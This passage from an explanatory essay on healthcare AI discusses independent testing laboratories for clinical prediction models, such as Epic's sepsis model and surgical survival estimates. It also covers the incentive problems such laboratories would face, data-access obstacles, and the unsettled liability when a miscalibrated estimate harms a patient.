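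The main scientific objection is that one laboratory's result may not hold elsewhere, as Youssef and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023). Later results for Epic's second version support this, since the threshold for catching 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. But the first version did badly in one health system after another, and a laboratory with records from a few of them would probably have found this before hundreds of hospitals bought it. Central tests are good at catching models that perform poorly nearly everywhere, but hospitals would still have to adjust the level of the estimates for their own patients, which takes less data than a full test.

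Access to data is a more practical obstacle, because hospitals are reluctant to hand over patient records and often can't legally do so. The four health systems in the 2026 study avoided this problem by each running the same analysis on its own records, and the researchers combined only the results. A laboratory could work this way too if it had the model. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's model because their hospital already used it. A laboratory testing products before sale would need the company's cooperation or a law requiring it.

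If companies pay for testing and can choose their laboratory, laboratories have an incentive to be lenient to attract business. EU notified bodies face the same incentive. If hospitals pay, each has a reason to wait for another to go first. The Coalition for Health AI, which promoted the laboratories, has large technology companies and leading hospitals among its members, and in 2024 four Republican members of Congress objected that such organisations could end up judging their competitors' products. Public funding would remove some of these incentives, but it would be needed every year because drift makes test results go out of date.

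National audits already do part of this work for surgical survival estimates. The UK's cardiac and laparotomy audits hold outcome data and are independent of any company, so they could test commercial models on their records where those records include the inputs the models need. They are less independent when they check models they maintain themselves, and the same is true of the liver scheme's operator.

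Even an ideal laboratory would have trouble checking estimates for treatments that patients did not receive. In the FDA's lung-transplant example, the software is meant to help decide whether a patient should have a transplant, but it estimates survival only for people who have one. A laboratory could check that estimate against deaths after transplants. To advise a patient, a surgeon also needs the chance of survival without a transplant, and checking that requires a trial or the assumptions described in the first section.

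### Who answers for a wrong estimate

The law on responsibility for surgical AI is unsettled. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, asks whether the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer should be responsible for harm, and argues that the profession should decide before an accident forces it to. Congdon, in *AI in the OR*, also calls liability unresolved, citing a recalled navigation system for ear, nose and throat surgery. She quotes a surgeon from a focus group who said that responsibility ultimately falls on the surgeon. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* warns instead that AI could weaken surgeons' authority and leave a team unsure who is in charge.

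In the US, decision-support software can be exempt from regulation partly because a professional, in this case the surgeon, is supposed to review its reasoning and not rely mainly on it. If an estimate is wrong, the company can argue that the surgeon should have noticed. This is unfair when the fault is poor calibration, which no surgeon can detect from one patient's estimate.

An injured patient or a bereaved family would also struggle to prove that the estimate was wrong, because one patient's outcome proves almost nothing. They would need to know what happened to hundreds of other patients with similar estimates, and the hospital or company would probably hold those records, if anyone had kept them. Requiring hospitals to store each estimate with the patient's eventual outcome would help patients and families, and give independent testers most of what they need.
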